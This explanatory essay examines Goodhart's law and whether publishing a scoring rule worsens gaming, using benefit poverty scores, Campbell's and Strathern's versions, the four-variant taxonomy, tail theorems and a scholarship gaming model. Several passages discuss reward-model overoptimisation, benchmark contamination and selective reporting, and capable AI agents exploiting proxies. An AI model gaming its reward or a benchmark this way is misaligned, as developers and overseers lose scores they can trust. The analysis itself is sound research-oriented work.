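# Goodhart's law and public criteria: what happens to a measure when its scoring rule is published

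## Goodhart's law and what it means to publish a criterion

According to Goodhart's law, a number that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people use the number to steer, reward or punish. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist who made the remark about the money supply in 1975. People now apply it to school tests, police statistics, university audits and AI models. Goodhart's remark does not imply that an evaluator who wants honest scores should keep the scoring rule private, although people often draw that conclusion. Secrecy may be good advice in some cases, but much depends on which part of the rule the subjects get to know.

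### A benefits agency and its score

Suppose an agency wants to pay a monthly benefit to poor households. It cannot see how poor a household is, because informal earnings leave no records and people have a reason to understate their income when asked. So the agency sends a surveyor with a questionnaire of perhaps twenty items and adds up points for signs of a better living standard, such as 10 for a refrigerator, 8 for a cement floor, and 15 for a family member with a formal job. A household that scores below 40 gets the benefit. Colombia and other countries have targeted benefits with this kind of score.

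The agency is the *evaluator* and the household is the *subject*. The *goal* is the quality the evaluator cares about but cannot observe directly, which is the household's real living standard. The refrigerator, the floor and the job are *proxies*, which the surveyor can observe and the agency uses in place of the goal. The *criterion*, or scoring rule, is the whole procedure that turns the surveyor's observations into a verdict, including the points and the cut-off.

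A household with 46 points carries its refrigerator to a neighbour's house before the surveyor comes, and scores 36. It now receives the benefit, though it lives as well as before. This is *gaming*: moving the score in the rewarded direction without changing the goal. Most tests reward a high score, so gaming usually means raising the score without raising the goal. *Genuine improvement* means raising the score by raising the goal. If a daughter finds a formal job, the household gains 15 points and deserves them, because it is better off.

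In the benefits case, the agency pays for low scores, so a household whose circumstances improve can lose money. It might even turn the job down to stay under 40. That is not gaming on this definition, because the score is still accurate, but it is not what the agency wanted. A school that faces an exam is in a different position, because its pupils can earn higher marks by learning more. What subjects do with knowledge of the rule depends a good deal on whether they have an honest way to get a better result.

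Adding more proxies to counter gaming can backfire. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) cites a 2013 finding that using more poverty indicators can worsen the targeting of benefits when the officials running the scheme are corruptible, because the extra indicators make eligibility harder to verify.

An evaluator who wants to change behaviour, and not only measure it, has to tell people something about what counts. The University of Bonn (2023) retells a case from colonial Hanoi, where the French government paid rat catchers for every tail they handed in. Soon people saw live rats without tails in the city, presumably spared so that they could breed, and some catchers set up rat farms. The tails were a poor proxy for the goal of having fewer rats, but a secret bounty would have produced no tails.

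### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's own case came from monetary policy and involved no scored subjects of this kind. In the early 1970s central banks were turning to targets for the quantity of money as a way to control inflation. For this to work, economists had to be able to predict the demand for money, meaning how much money people would hold, from incomes and interest rates. Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, estimated that relationship and found it quite stable, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broad measure, £M3, that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used his work as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending in 1971.

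The broad-money equation broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the breakdown to the change of regime, though critics blamed lax monetary policy. Banks that were now free to compete for deposits bid so hard that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. The M1 equation held up. Goodhart noticed that similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

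That observation led him to remark, at a conference in Sydney in 1975, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. As Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, the law concerns relationships that were real but depended on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The Bank had just changed those institutions in Britain.

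Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about evaluating social programmes, reached a similar idea independently. According to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), he reached it first. Campbell presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* in Hungary in May 1974 and published the paper in 1976. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to damage the activity it was meant to track.

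One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Departments under pressure to raise it could delay recording a complaint until they had solved the case, which made the statistic misleading. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. This corrupted criminal justice as well as the statistic. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

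The most quoted wording of Goodhart's law came two decades later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, a study of the spread of audit in British universities, was rewording Hoskin (1996), who had restated the law in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less well between students the more everyone expects to get one. Later writers often credit her sentence to Goodhart; *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* does so, with the date 1975.

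Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make different claims. Goodhart said only that a correlation will *tend* to collapse. In the benefits agency's case, owning a refrigerator would tend to stop predicting how well a family lives. Campbell said that the damage grows as people use the indicator more, and that it extends to the thing being measured, as when families go without refrigerators or jobs to keep their benefits. Strathern's version has no degrees, and taken literally it is too strong. A poverty score that loses a tenth of its accuracy under pressure may still identify poor households better than anything else the agency could afford. *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes formal work that separates the cases where optimising a proxy still serves the goal from those where it does harm.

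Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern also did not require that the subjects know the rule. In Goodhart's account of 1972 and 1973, banks with no score to raise broke his equation by competing for market share. Some later explanations do involve knowledge of the rule. In his encyclopedia entry, Goodhart observes that people under control usually have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to meet the target, which they can hardly do without some idea of what it is. He adds that the authorities may also adjust their behaviour, overlooking manipulation so that they can claim success. Strathern (2000), in *The Tyranny of Transparency*, describes academics who know that an audit tests how auditable they are. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model people who face a prediction formula and alter its inputs at a cost to themselves.

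Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish at least four mechanisms, only some of which require those being measured to know anything about the rule. Keeping the rule secret might therefore prevent some of the failures the law covers, but it could not prevent the rest.

### What "public" can mean

An evaluator can disclose only part of a criterion, and some parts are more useful than others to someone who wants to game it. The table lists seven *disclosure levels* for the household with 46 points.

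| Level | What the household knows | What it can do with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some score decides who gets the benefit | Try to look poor, and guess |
| Features | Refrigerators, floors and formal jobs count | Hide the refrigerator, without knowing whether that is enough |
| Weights | A refrigerator is 10 points, a cement floor 8, a formal job 15 | Work out its own score and pick the cheapest thing to hide |
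| Pass mark | Households below 40 qualify | See that it must lose seven points, so the refrigerator alone will do |
| Items | The exact question is whether the home has a *working* refrigerator | Pull out a fuse and answer truthfully |
| Timing | The surveyor comes on Tuesday morning | Do without the refrigerator for one morning only |
| Grader's code | The agency's program counts a blank answer as zero points | Leave the line blank and lie to nobody |

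The order runs roughly from general to particular knowledge, but an evaluator can skip levels. The agency could announce the cut-off but not the weights. The household would then know that it needs a score under 40, but not that its score is 46. Examination boards commonly publish the syllabus, the marks for each paper and the exam date, but keep the questions secret until the morning of the exam.

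Features and items are easy to confuse, but in a test of knowledge they differ greatly. "Fractions" on a syllabus is a feature, and a particular sum is an item. A pupil who knows that fractions will come up has to learn fractions, but one who has seen the sum only has to remember the answer.

Campbell also described an American school experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. They defended themselves by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Most people thought it a scandal, but Campbell noted that educators were still arguing about whether contractors should be allowed to drill pupils on similar items from other tests.

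AI developers face the same difficulty with benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which they compare models. A model is trained on an enormous body of text, and if that text includes the test items, the model may have been trained on the answers. This is called *contamination*, and the usual remedy is a *held-out test*, whose items the evaluator never releases. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists training on public data that includes a benchmark's items as one way the benchmark's scores stop reflecting the capability it was meant to detect, along with selective reporting and tuning toward the raters' preferences. A held-out test does not stop a developer from reporting only its good results.

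The evaluator can leave items and timing to chance, unlike weights and pass marks. The agency might print its whole scoring table and then pick by lottery which homes an inspector will visit without warning. The *draw* is whatever part of an evaluation the evaluator settles by chance or holds back (which item, which day, which case).

Many disputes about secrecy arise because people have different levels of disclosure in mind. A minister calls a poverty score public because the agency has printed the questionnaire, while a lawyer for the claimants calls it secret because nobody outside the agency has seen the weights. Both are right. A claimant contesting a refusal needs the features, weights and cut-off to check the calculation, but has no use for the date of the surveyor's next round. An official who fears gaming may worry about that date and have no strong objection to releasing the weights.

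People similarly apply evidence from one level to another where it doesn't fit. The Texarkana case is a good reason to keep test items secret, but it gives little reason to hide the weights of a poverty score. A household that knows the weights still has to change or hide its refrigerator, floor or job to affect its score, and some of those are expensive to change or hard to hide.

Subjects can also learn a rule that was never published, or fail to learn one that was, and the score is affected by what they have learned. Households may learn much of a rule the agency never released, because surveyors talk and neighbours who got different verdicts compare their answers. The agency may also publish a forty-page manual that no household reads.

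People disagree about whether a criterion measures its goal better or worse once its subjects know it. Some would keep the criterion secret, because a household cannot hide the right things if it does not know which things count. Others would publish it and choose weights that account for the expected gaming. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* offers a method for estimating a rule that is meant to work even when it is fully transparent. A third group would publish the rule but keep secret which households have been randomly selected for inspection, so that every household can know the points and the cut-off but not whether an inspector will visit.

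## Four ways a measure fails, and which of them publication sets off

*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) named the four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant later gave them formulas and sub-types. In their set-up, the evaluator keeps every case whose measured value reaches a threshold. The gap is the difference between the measured value and the goal.

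Roughly, regressional failure needs only selection, and extremal failure needs strong pressure on the proxy. Causal failure tends to get worse once subjects learn which features count, and adversarial failure tends to depend most on knowledge of the scoring rule. There are exceptions that matter to an evaluator deciding what to publish.

### Regressional failure

Suppose a score is quality plus noise. The two are independent, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero and variance one. A subject who scores 3 then has an expected quality of 1.5. The general formula, when both means are zero, is

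expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

which here gives 3 × 1/(1 + 1). The noise favours nobody on average, but people with very high scores tend to have been lucky as well as good, and with equal variances luck accounts for half the score. If the noise had three times the variance of quality, a score of 3 would mean an expected quality of only 0.75.

Garrabrant's example is height in basketball. Height helps, but he notes that the best player was only 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. He calls this by far the most benign of the four failures, since the highest scorer is still the best bet. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this failure does not feel like something the original law was about. The objection seems fair because Goodhart described a relationship that broke, while here the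 evaluator only misreads a relationship between score and quality that holds throughout.

An evaluator who knows the variances can correct the misreading by halving every score. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that this removes the predictable disappointment but does not necessarily improve the choice, since halving does not change the ranking. In their example of a case where the correction does help, quality has a variance of one, and the instrument adds or subtracts exactly 10 on the toss of a coin. A score of 10.5 then almost certainly means a quality of 0.5, while a score of −8 almost certainly means a quality of 2, so the evaluator should choose the lower score.

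This happens even when the subjects know nothing about the rule, as it would if they were seed potatoes. But publication can change the amount of noise. If some households know how to hide a refrigerator and others don't, scores will vary for reasons unrelated to living standards. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 2, the expected quality at a score of 3 falls from 1.5 to 1. Publication can also reduce noise. If well-connected households have already learned a secret rule from the surveyors, publishing it gives the rest the same chance, and if every household then lowers its score by ten points, the ranking stays the same.

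### Extremal failure

A relationship learned from ordinary cases may not hold for extreme ones. Garrabrant's example is the relationship between height and basketball ability. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. In what they call model insufficiency, a single relationship holds everywhere, but the evaluator has learned too simple a version of it. Say an essay of L words is worth L − L²/1000 points to its reader. An evaluator who has only seen essays of up to 50 words finds that the longest are worth 47.5 points and concludes that each word is worth about a point. By that rule a 1,000-word essay should be worth 1,000 points, but it is worth nothing, because the value peaks at 500 words and then falls.

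In a change of regime, the relationship between a measure and what it is meant to track changes beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its readings predict storm damage well in ordinary weather but badly in the most destructive storms.

An evaluator can push a proxy to its extremes even when the subjects don't know the rule. A scout who picks the tallest of ten applicants will rarely get someone like Robert Wadlow, but a scout who picks the tallest person in the world always will. Publishing the rule adds pressure from the subjects, who can then produce values that never occurred in the evaluator's data. If a school announces a bonus for every word, pupils who used to write 50-word essays will soon submit 1,000-word ones.

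One remedy is to select less aggressively, as in the *quantilization* method that Demski and Garrabrant describe. The evaluator chooses at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution of options, instead of taking the best one. If the average error over the whole distribution is at most c, the expected overestimate cannot exceed c/f. With an average error of 0.01, choosing from the top tenth limits the overestimate to 0.1, and choosing from the top hundredth limits it to 1. This limit holds whether the rule is secret or public, provided the distribution stays the same. But publishing the rule may change the distribution, because the trusted one describes the options as they were before anyone aimed at the score.

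### Causal failure

Umbrellas and rain go together, but carrying an umbrella will not make it rain. Causal failure happens when someone raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three such interventions:

- *On a shared cause.* Scores on two tests go together partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains that skill directly, one test is likely to predict the other less well than before.
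- *On an intermediary.* A household's living standard affects how much electricity it uses, and the agency reads the meter. If the state rations every home to the same amount, the reading no longer carries any information about living standards.
- *On the measure itself.* A teacher changes the marks.

Manheim and Garrabrant define causal failure as damage done by the evaluator, so secrecy doesn't prevent it. If a benefits agency gives refrigerators to poor households, owning one stops being a sign of wealth, even if no household has heard of the score. A teacher who changes marks produces a causal failure if the teacher is the evaluator, but an adversarial failure if the teacher is being scored. The guess that causal failure worsens when subjects learn the features is therefore right about the mechanism, but once subjects exploit it, Manheim and Garrabrant would call the failure adversarial.

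Garrabrant distinguishes causal failure from the rest by noting that it disappears if one selects cases with a high proxy value but does not intervene to raise that value. An evaluator who selects among existing cases therefore avoids causal failure as long as nobody else changes the cases in response. Subjects' knowledge of a published feature need not do harm either if the feature is itself a cause of the goal, because a subject who works on the feature then raises both.

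### Adversarial failure

Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it by whether the evaluator's incentives gave that party a reason to act.

When the evaluator gives the subject its reason to game the measure, the result is called a cobra effect, after a story, perhaps untrue, in which people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty. The subject pursues the evaluator's measure in addition to its original aims. In a *normal* cobra effect, the subject changes something the evaluator had treated as fixed, as the breeders did with the supply of snakes. In a *non-causal* one, the subject only selects which cases are measured. For example, a surgeon whose pay depends on survival rates can turn away the sickest patients without treating anyone differently.

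Even when the evaluator offers no incentive, a subject can exploit the choice of measure. Manheim and Garrabrant name this case after Campbell's law. In their model, the measure equals the evaluator's goal plus an error X. The subject sees the measure and looks for options in which X and the subject's own goal are both high (the model multiplies the two). Suppose a ministry builds the roads with the best official cost-benefit scores. A construction company that knows the scoring formula can, without falsifying anything, propose only roads that are profitable to build and whose benefits the formula overstates. The ministry then picks the highest-scoring proposals and ends up serving the company's goal.

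All of these subjects exploit the proxy, and most of them want it to keep working. The household that hides its refrigerator gains only as long as the agency trusts the score. Someone who deliberately spoils a measure wants it to stop working. An opponent of the benefit scheme, for example, might spread false advice so that thousands of families answer the questionnaire at random, hoping that the agency will abandon it. Knowing the features, weights and pass mark helps an exploiter a good deal, but a spoiler may need to know very little, because random answers damage almost any rule.

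*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. Manheim and Garrabrant partly concede this when they write that other agents produce their effects through the earlier mechanisms. The category identifies who causes a failure more than how it happens. It is also the only one of the four for which Garrabrant suggests secrecy, such as not telling employees which metrics their employer uses, though he doubts this would work against a superintelligent adversary. Secrecy would also do little in his example of aspiring professional basketball players, who may lie about their height because they know, even without a published rule, that scouts like tall players.

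### Failure without disclosure, and disclosure without failure

An experiment with language models shows how far a measure can fail even when nobody being scored learns anything. A *reward model* is a program trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its score to improve a language model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when developers push that score too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model as the goal and trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, to imitate it.

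In one method, the language model wrote n answers, with n as high as 60,000, and the experimenters kept the one with the highest proxy score. As n increased, the gold score rose at first and later fell. The language model itself did not change, so selection alone caused the fall. The other method was reinforcement learning, where the model does change in response to its scores, which one can regard as a form of disclosure. Plotted against the proxy score, the gold score followed a similar curve under both methods, though its peak was somewhat higher under reinforcement learning.

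Gao and colleagues matched their curves to the four variants. They attributed the gold score's slower rise, compared with the proxy's, to regressional failure. Regressional failure could not explain why the gold score then fell, because if quality is normally distributed and the noise is normal or tightly bounded, expected quality always increases with the score. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal failure. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They expected causal failure to look like regressional failure in their data. They set adversarial failure aside because models of GPT-3's generation were not capable enough for it, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that were.

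Demski and Garrabrant order the variants by how much optimisation it takes before each tends to appear: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. If they are ordered by how much they depend on disclosure, extremal comes before causal. The distinction between optimisation and disclosure matters most for adversarial failure, which in their account can arise inside the evaluator's own search, because a large enough space of options will contain some that behave like adversaries even if nobody put them there.

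Repeated selection can also have the same effect as knowing the scoring rule. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection, where each generation of cases derives from those that did well in the last. Suppose a city uses a secret formula every year to decide which tutoring companies keep their contracts, and new companies copy the survivors. After ten years, the companies still in business will have habits that suit the formula, such as drilling, even though none of them knows what it is.

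There are also exceptions in the other direction, where subjects know the rule and distort their reports but the evaluator loses nothing. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent that reports how likely its project is to succeed. The evaluator rewards accuracy and also uses the report to decide whether the project may go ahead. Suppose the penalty is 100 times the squared error, approval is worth 4 points to the agent, and the evaluator wants to approve projects with at least a 60 per cent chance of success. If the evaluator sets the threshold at 60 per cent, an agent that believes its chance is 50 per cent will report 60, because exaggerating adds one point to its penalty on average and approval brings four. Every agent that believes its chance is 40 per cent or more is approved.

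Now the evaluator moves the bar to 80 per cent. An agent that believes 60 per cent has to overstate by 20 percentage points to win approval, and so loses exactly the 4 points that approval is worth. Less confident agents won't seek approval and more confident ones will, so the evaluator reaches the same verdicts as if it knew their beliefs, even though many of the reports are still false. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar exists for every scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty, provided approval is not worth too much, and that the bar does not depend on how beliefs vary across agents. The evaluator must know what approval is worth to agents relative to accuracy, and if that differs between agents, a single bar will not sort them perfectly.

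### How bad it gets: the tail of the gap

Mathematical work on the law has concentrated on how severe the failure is. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as the goal plus a gap, and the evaluator raises the passing score so that an ever smaller share passes. The paper calls the law *weak* when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and *strong* when it is harmful. Which one occurs depends on the tails of the distributions of the goal and the gap, meaning how often very large values turn up. Such values are extremely rare in a normal distribution and much more common in a power law, as with the sizes of cities. The table gives the paper's results for a gap that is independent of the goal.

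| Goal | Gap | What happens as the bar rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, while its correlation with the measure among those who pass falls slowly towards zero |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises and then levels off, and the correlation drops to zero |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its average before any selection, and the correlation turns negative on the way |
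| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure stays excellent, with a correlation close to one |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation turns negative, in one example only at about the top four-millionth |

The negative correlations can be explained by how far subjects overshoot the bar. Let the bar be 10, and let the gap follow a power law in which gaps larger than x average four-thirds of x. A subject with a goal value of 1 needs a gap of at least 9 to pass, so those who pass have an average gap of 12 and an average score of 13. A subject with a goal value of 0 needs a gap of at least 10, so those who pass have an average score of 13.3. Among those who pass, worse subjects therefore score higher on average. With an exponential gap, the average overshoot is the same for everybody, so differences in score above the bar carry no information about the goal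 value. With a normal gap, subjects who need a larger gap to pass overshoot by less on average, so the ranking remains somewhat informative.

When quality and noise are normally distributed, a measure loses value slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the two have equal variances, as in the earlier example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formulas imply a correlation between score and quality of 0.71 over the whole population, about 0.30 among the top 1 per cent and about 0.18 among the top millionth. The measure can fail much sooner when the noise has a heavy tail. They estimate that, even with a correlation of 0.9, selecting much less than the top half can be counterproductive, and that an evaluator would need a correlation of 0.99995 to select the top 1 per cent safely. These figures are a rough guide from their bounded cases. If the goal also has a heavy tail, the problem begins only at much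 stricter cutoffs.

They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations shape a user's taste. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The simulated user was not trying to game the measure, yet the setting with the highest measured value, 61,099, had a true value of 986. The highest true value available was 56,539.

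Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal, and classify outcomes mainly by what happens to the goal. In the *benign* form, the measure loses its correlation with the goal, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the *weak* form the goal stays below its maximum, and in the *strong* form it falls to its minimum. These labels don't exactly match those in the earlier paper. A bounded goal with an independent power-law gap counted as strong in 2024 because the correlation became negative. Under the 2025 definitions it is weak, because the goal only falls back to its average.

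When the goal and the gap are both normal and the goal has the larger variance, the outcome is benign whatever the dependence between them. A negative covariance even raises the expected goal of those who clear a given pass mark, but it lowers the expected goal of those selected when the number of places is fixed. For example, if the goal has variance 1 and the gap 0.5, a covariance of −0.3 lowers the correlation between score and goal to 0.74, from 0.82 at zero covariance, so the top tenth is worse on average. One would expect a negative covariance if weaker subjects inflated their scores more than strong ones did.

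Dependence between the gap and the goal does the most harm when the gap has a heavy tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large gaps occur with small values of the goal, and the goal falls to its minimum as the bar rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already found a case in which the goal falls without limit, even though the gap has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. An evaluator who checked only the gap's mean and variance at each level would therefore miss the problem.

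Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from such results that the strong form is the plausible default for general-purpose AI and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The first claim is harder to accept, because the theorems do not show that a heavy tail is more likely, although not knowing the tail is a reason for caution. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a similar warning based on a different model, in which a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless its proxy is astronomically detailed. In the same model, a modest proxy can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Both arguments concern the strength of the pressure and do not involve disclosure.

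The tail theorems also do not model anyone who reads the rule. In them, optimisation means selecting cases above a threshold from a population with a given distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi state that they do not consider malicious or adversarial players, and they refer to Hennessy and Goodhart for a model in which people alter their own data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave to future work whether bad actors could thicken the tail by feeding in bad data, and whether uncertainty about which of several measures will count could protect the goal.

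Publishing a rule changes the population that these theorems take as given. If subjects can use the knowledge to add at most five marks, the gap grows a little and the tail of its distribution stays the same. But if one subject in a thousand finds a trick worth five hundred marks, almost everyone at the top of the list will be there because of the trick. Which of these happens depends on how hard it is for subjects to change their scores.

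## How subjects respond to a known rule: a worked model

Suppose a foundation awards scholarships based on one entrance test. It wants the size of each award to match the applicant's quality, meaning how well prepared the applicant is, but it sees only the test score. Some applicants can raise their scores by paying for coaching that teaches them only test tricks. A small economic model shows how the harm from this coaching depends on the way the foundation uses the score.

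The main idea comes from Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019). People differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can improve on it for show, which is their *gaming ability*. As the reward for a high score grows, scores become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about underlying quality. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), they work out which rule an evaluator should choose, given that people will respond to it.

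### The applicant's choice

Let q be an applicant's quality and m the marks the applicant gains by gaming, so the score is x = q + m. The foundation pays w·x plus a constant, where w is the weight it puts on the score. One extra mark is worth w to the applicant.

Gaining m marks costs the applicant m²/(2g), where g is gaming ability. An applicant with g = 2 pays 0.25 for the first mark and 0.75 for the second, while one with g = 1 pays twice as much for each. The cost of a little more gaming is m/g per mark, so the applicant stops when m/g reaches w. That gives

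m = w·g.

Quality does not appear in this formula. A strong and a weak applicant with the same gaming ability add the same number of marks.

The score is now x = q + w·g. Let q and g be independent, each with a variance of 1, and let g be positive with an average of 2. The award misses the applicant's quality by

w·(q + w·g) + constant − q = w²·g − (1 − w)·q + constant.

The foundation can set the constant so that the average miss is zero, which takes out the average amount of gaming. Only the variation is left, and the mean squared error is

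error = (1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving too little credit for real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from rewarding differences in gaming ability. The second term rises steeply because a higher weight makes applicants game more and also increases the credit they get for each mark gained by gaming.

If every applicant had a gaming ability of 2, all scores would rise by 2w and the foundation could subtract that amount. Frankel and Kartik stress that the harm in this model comes from differences in how people respond. They note an exception when the test has a maximum mark, because uniform gaming can then push many people up against it and make them indistinguishable.

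### Three ways to set the weight

The foundation's first data come from years when no money depended on the test. Nobody gamed it, so score and quality were the same and the best weight was 1. Once the foundation publishes that rule, the error is 0 + 1 = 1. Giving everyone the same award (w = 0) also has an error of 1, so the test, which used to measure quality perfectly, is now no better than no test. The published rule's error is 1 only if the foundation has corrected the constant. If it keeps the old one, the average award is 2 too high and the error is 5.

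The obvious remedy is to fit the rule again on the new scores. When applicants are responding to a weight w, the best straight-line prediction of quality from score has a slope of

Cov(q, x)/Var(x) = 1/(1 + w²).

After a year at w = 1, the slope is 0.5. The foundation publishes 0.5 as the new weight, applicants game less, and the next year's slope is 0.8. Repeating this gives slopes of 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and the sequence settles at about 0.68, where the weight equals the slope it produces. The error there is about 0.32.

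The foundation can do better by publishing a lower weight and keeping to it. The error is smallest when 2w³ + w = 1, which gives w ≈ 0.59 and an error of about 0.29. Frankel and Kartik give the same two weights for this case.

| Rule | Weight | Slope a refit would give | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fit to clean data, then publish | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Refit until nothing changes | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
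| Publish a weaker weight and keep it | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

At a weight of 0.68, the foundation makes the best possible use of the scores it has, so lowering the weight slightly would barely increase the error if the scores stayed the same. But the lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative. At 0.59, the foundation could reduce the error to 0.26 if it made full use of those better scores. Underusing them adds 0.03, but the resulting error of 0.29 is still lower than the 0.32 at 0.68. Applicants benefit too, because they spend about a quarter less on gaming than they would at 0.68.

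Once the applicants have sat the test expecting a weight of 0.59, the foundation will be tempted to switch to 0.74 for extra accuracy. Next year's applicants would expect this, and repeated switching would lead back to 0.68. *Commitment* means announcing a rule and applying it even when another rule would fit better afterwards, and here it is worth 0.03.

Committing to a rule can be worth much more when gaming ability and quality are negatively correlated. Frankel and Kartik mention online sellers who buy fake reviews and may also cut corners on their products. They show that when this correlation is almost perfect, and for suitable values of the other parameters, an evaluator who refits the rule can do hardly better than one who ignores the data, while the best committed rule has almost no error.

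An evaluator also needs some market power to benefit from commitment. A dominant search engine can decide to respond less to features that website owners manipulate. A college competing with many others gains little by underusing test scores, because applicants will still prepare for other colleges' admissions rules. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest reading the refitted rule as a prediction of what a competitive market will do. *Muddled Information* includes a related result, that showing people's actions to additional observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. In the scholarship model, suppose a second foundation starts using the same test, also at a weight of 0.59. Each mark now earns twice as much, applicants game twice as much, and the first foundation's error rises from 0.29 to 0.65 even though its own rule hasn't changed.

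### Hiding the weight

Frankel and Kartik's evaluator announces its rule. To see the effect of secrecy, suppose instead that the foundation hides the weight and the applicants guess that it is v. The figures that follow are illustrative, with variances chosen for convenience rather than measured in a real scheme.

Applicants now choose m = v·g, whatever the true weight is. If the foundation knows v, its best weight is 1/(1 + v²), and its error is

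error under secrecy = v²/(1 + v²).

| Applicants' guess v | Foundation's best hidden weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.50 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Secrecy works better than the published weight of 0.59 only when v is below about 0.64. If applicants have no idea that the test matters, nobody games it, so secrecy works perfectly and the foundation can rely fully on the scores.

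When applicants guess the test's weight too high, secrecy does harm because the foundation can no longer discourage gaming by lowering the weight. Halving the weight halves the gaming if the rule is published, but doesn't reduce it if the rule is hidden, because applicants are responding to their guess. Suppose they remember that the weight used to be 1 and assume it still is. The foundation's error is then 0.50, but it would be 0.29 if the foundation told them that the test now counts for less. The difference of 0.21 is the *price of opacity*, the extra error from hiding the rule instead of publishing it.

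If applicants guess correctly, they expect a weight of 0.68, the one the foundation will find best. Secrecy then gives the same result as endless refitting. Frankel and Kartik describe that outcome as the equilibrium of a game in which the evaluator and the subjects move at the same time, so the evaluator can't commit to a rule in advance. In this model, then, secrecy helps only if subjects underestimate how much the score counts, and uncertainty alone isn't enough.

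Two assumptions in the table also make secrecy look better than it is. The first is that the foundation knows what applicants believe. If it thinks they guess 0.3 when they guess 0.8, it will rely on the scores too much and have an error of 0.55 instead of 0.39, even with the right constant. The second is that everyone makes the same guess. If half the applicants guess 0 and the other half guess 1, the second half gain two marks on average for reasons unrelated to quality. The foundation cannot tell the halves apart, so its error is 0.60, higher than if they had all guessed 1.

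### When refitting does not settle

Many organisations that use prediction models retrain them when they stop working. In the scholarship model, this leads to a stable rule, though not the best one, but only because the variance of gaming ability is low enough. Once it passes 4, the weights alternate instead of settling. If it were 8, the successive weights would be 1, 0.11, 0.91 and 0.13, and they would end up alternating between about 0.85 and 0.15. A high weight causes so much gaming that the score looks worthless, so retraining lowers the weight. Gaming then falls, the score looks trustworthy again, and retraining raises the weight. In the high-weight years the error is about 4.3, four times the error from ignoring the test. A constant weight of 0.34 would have kept the error at 0.54.

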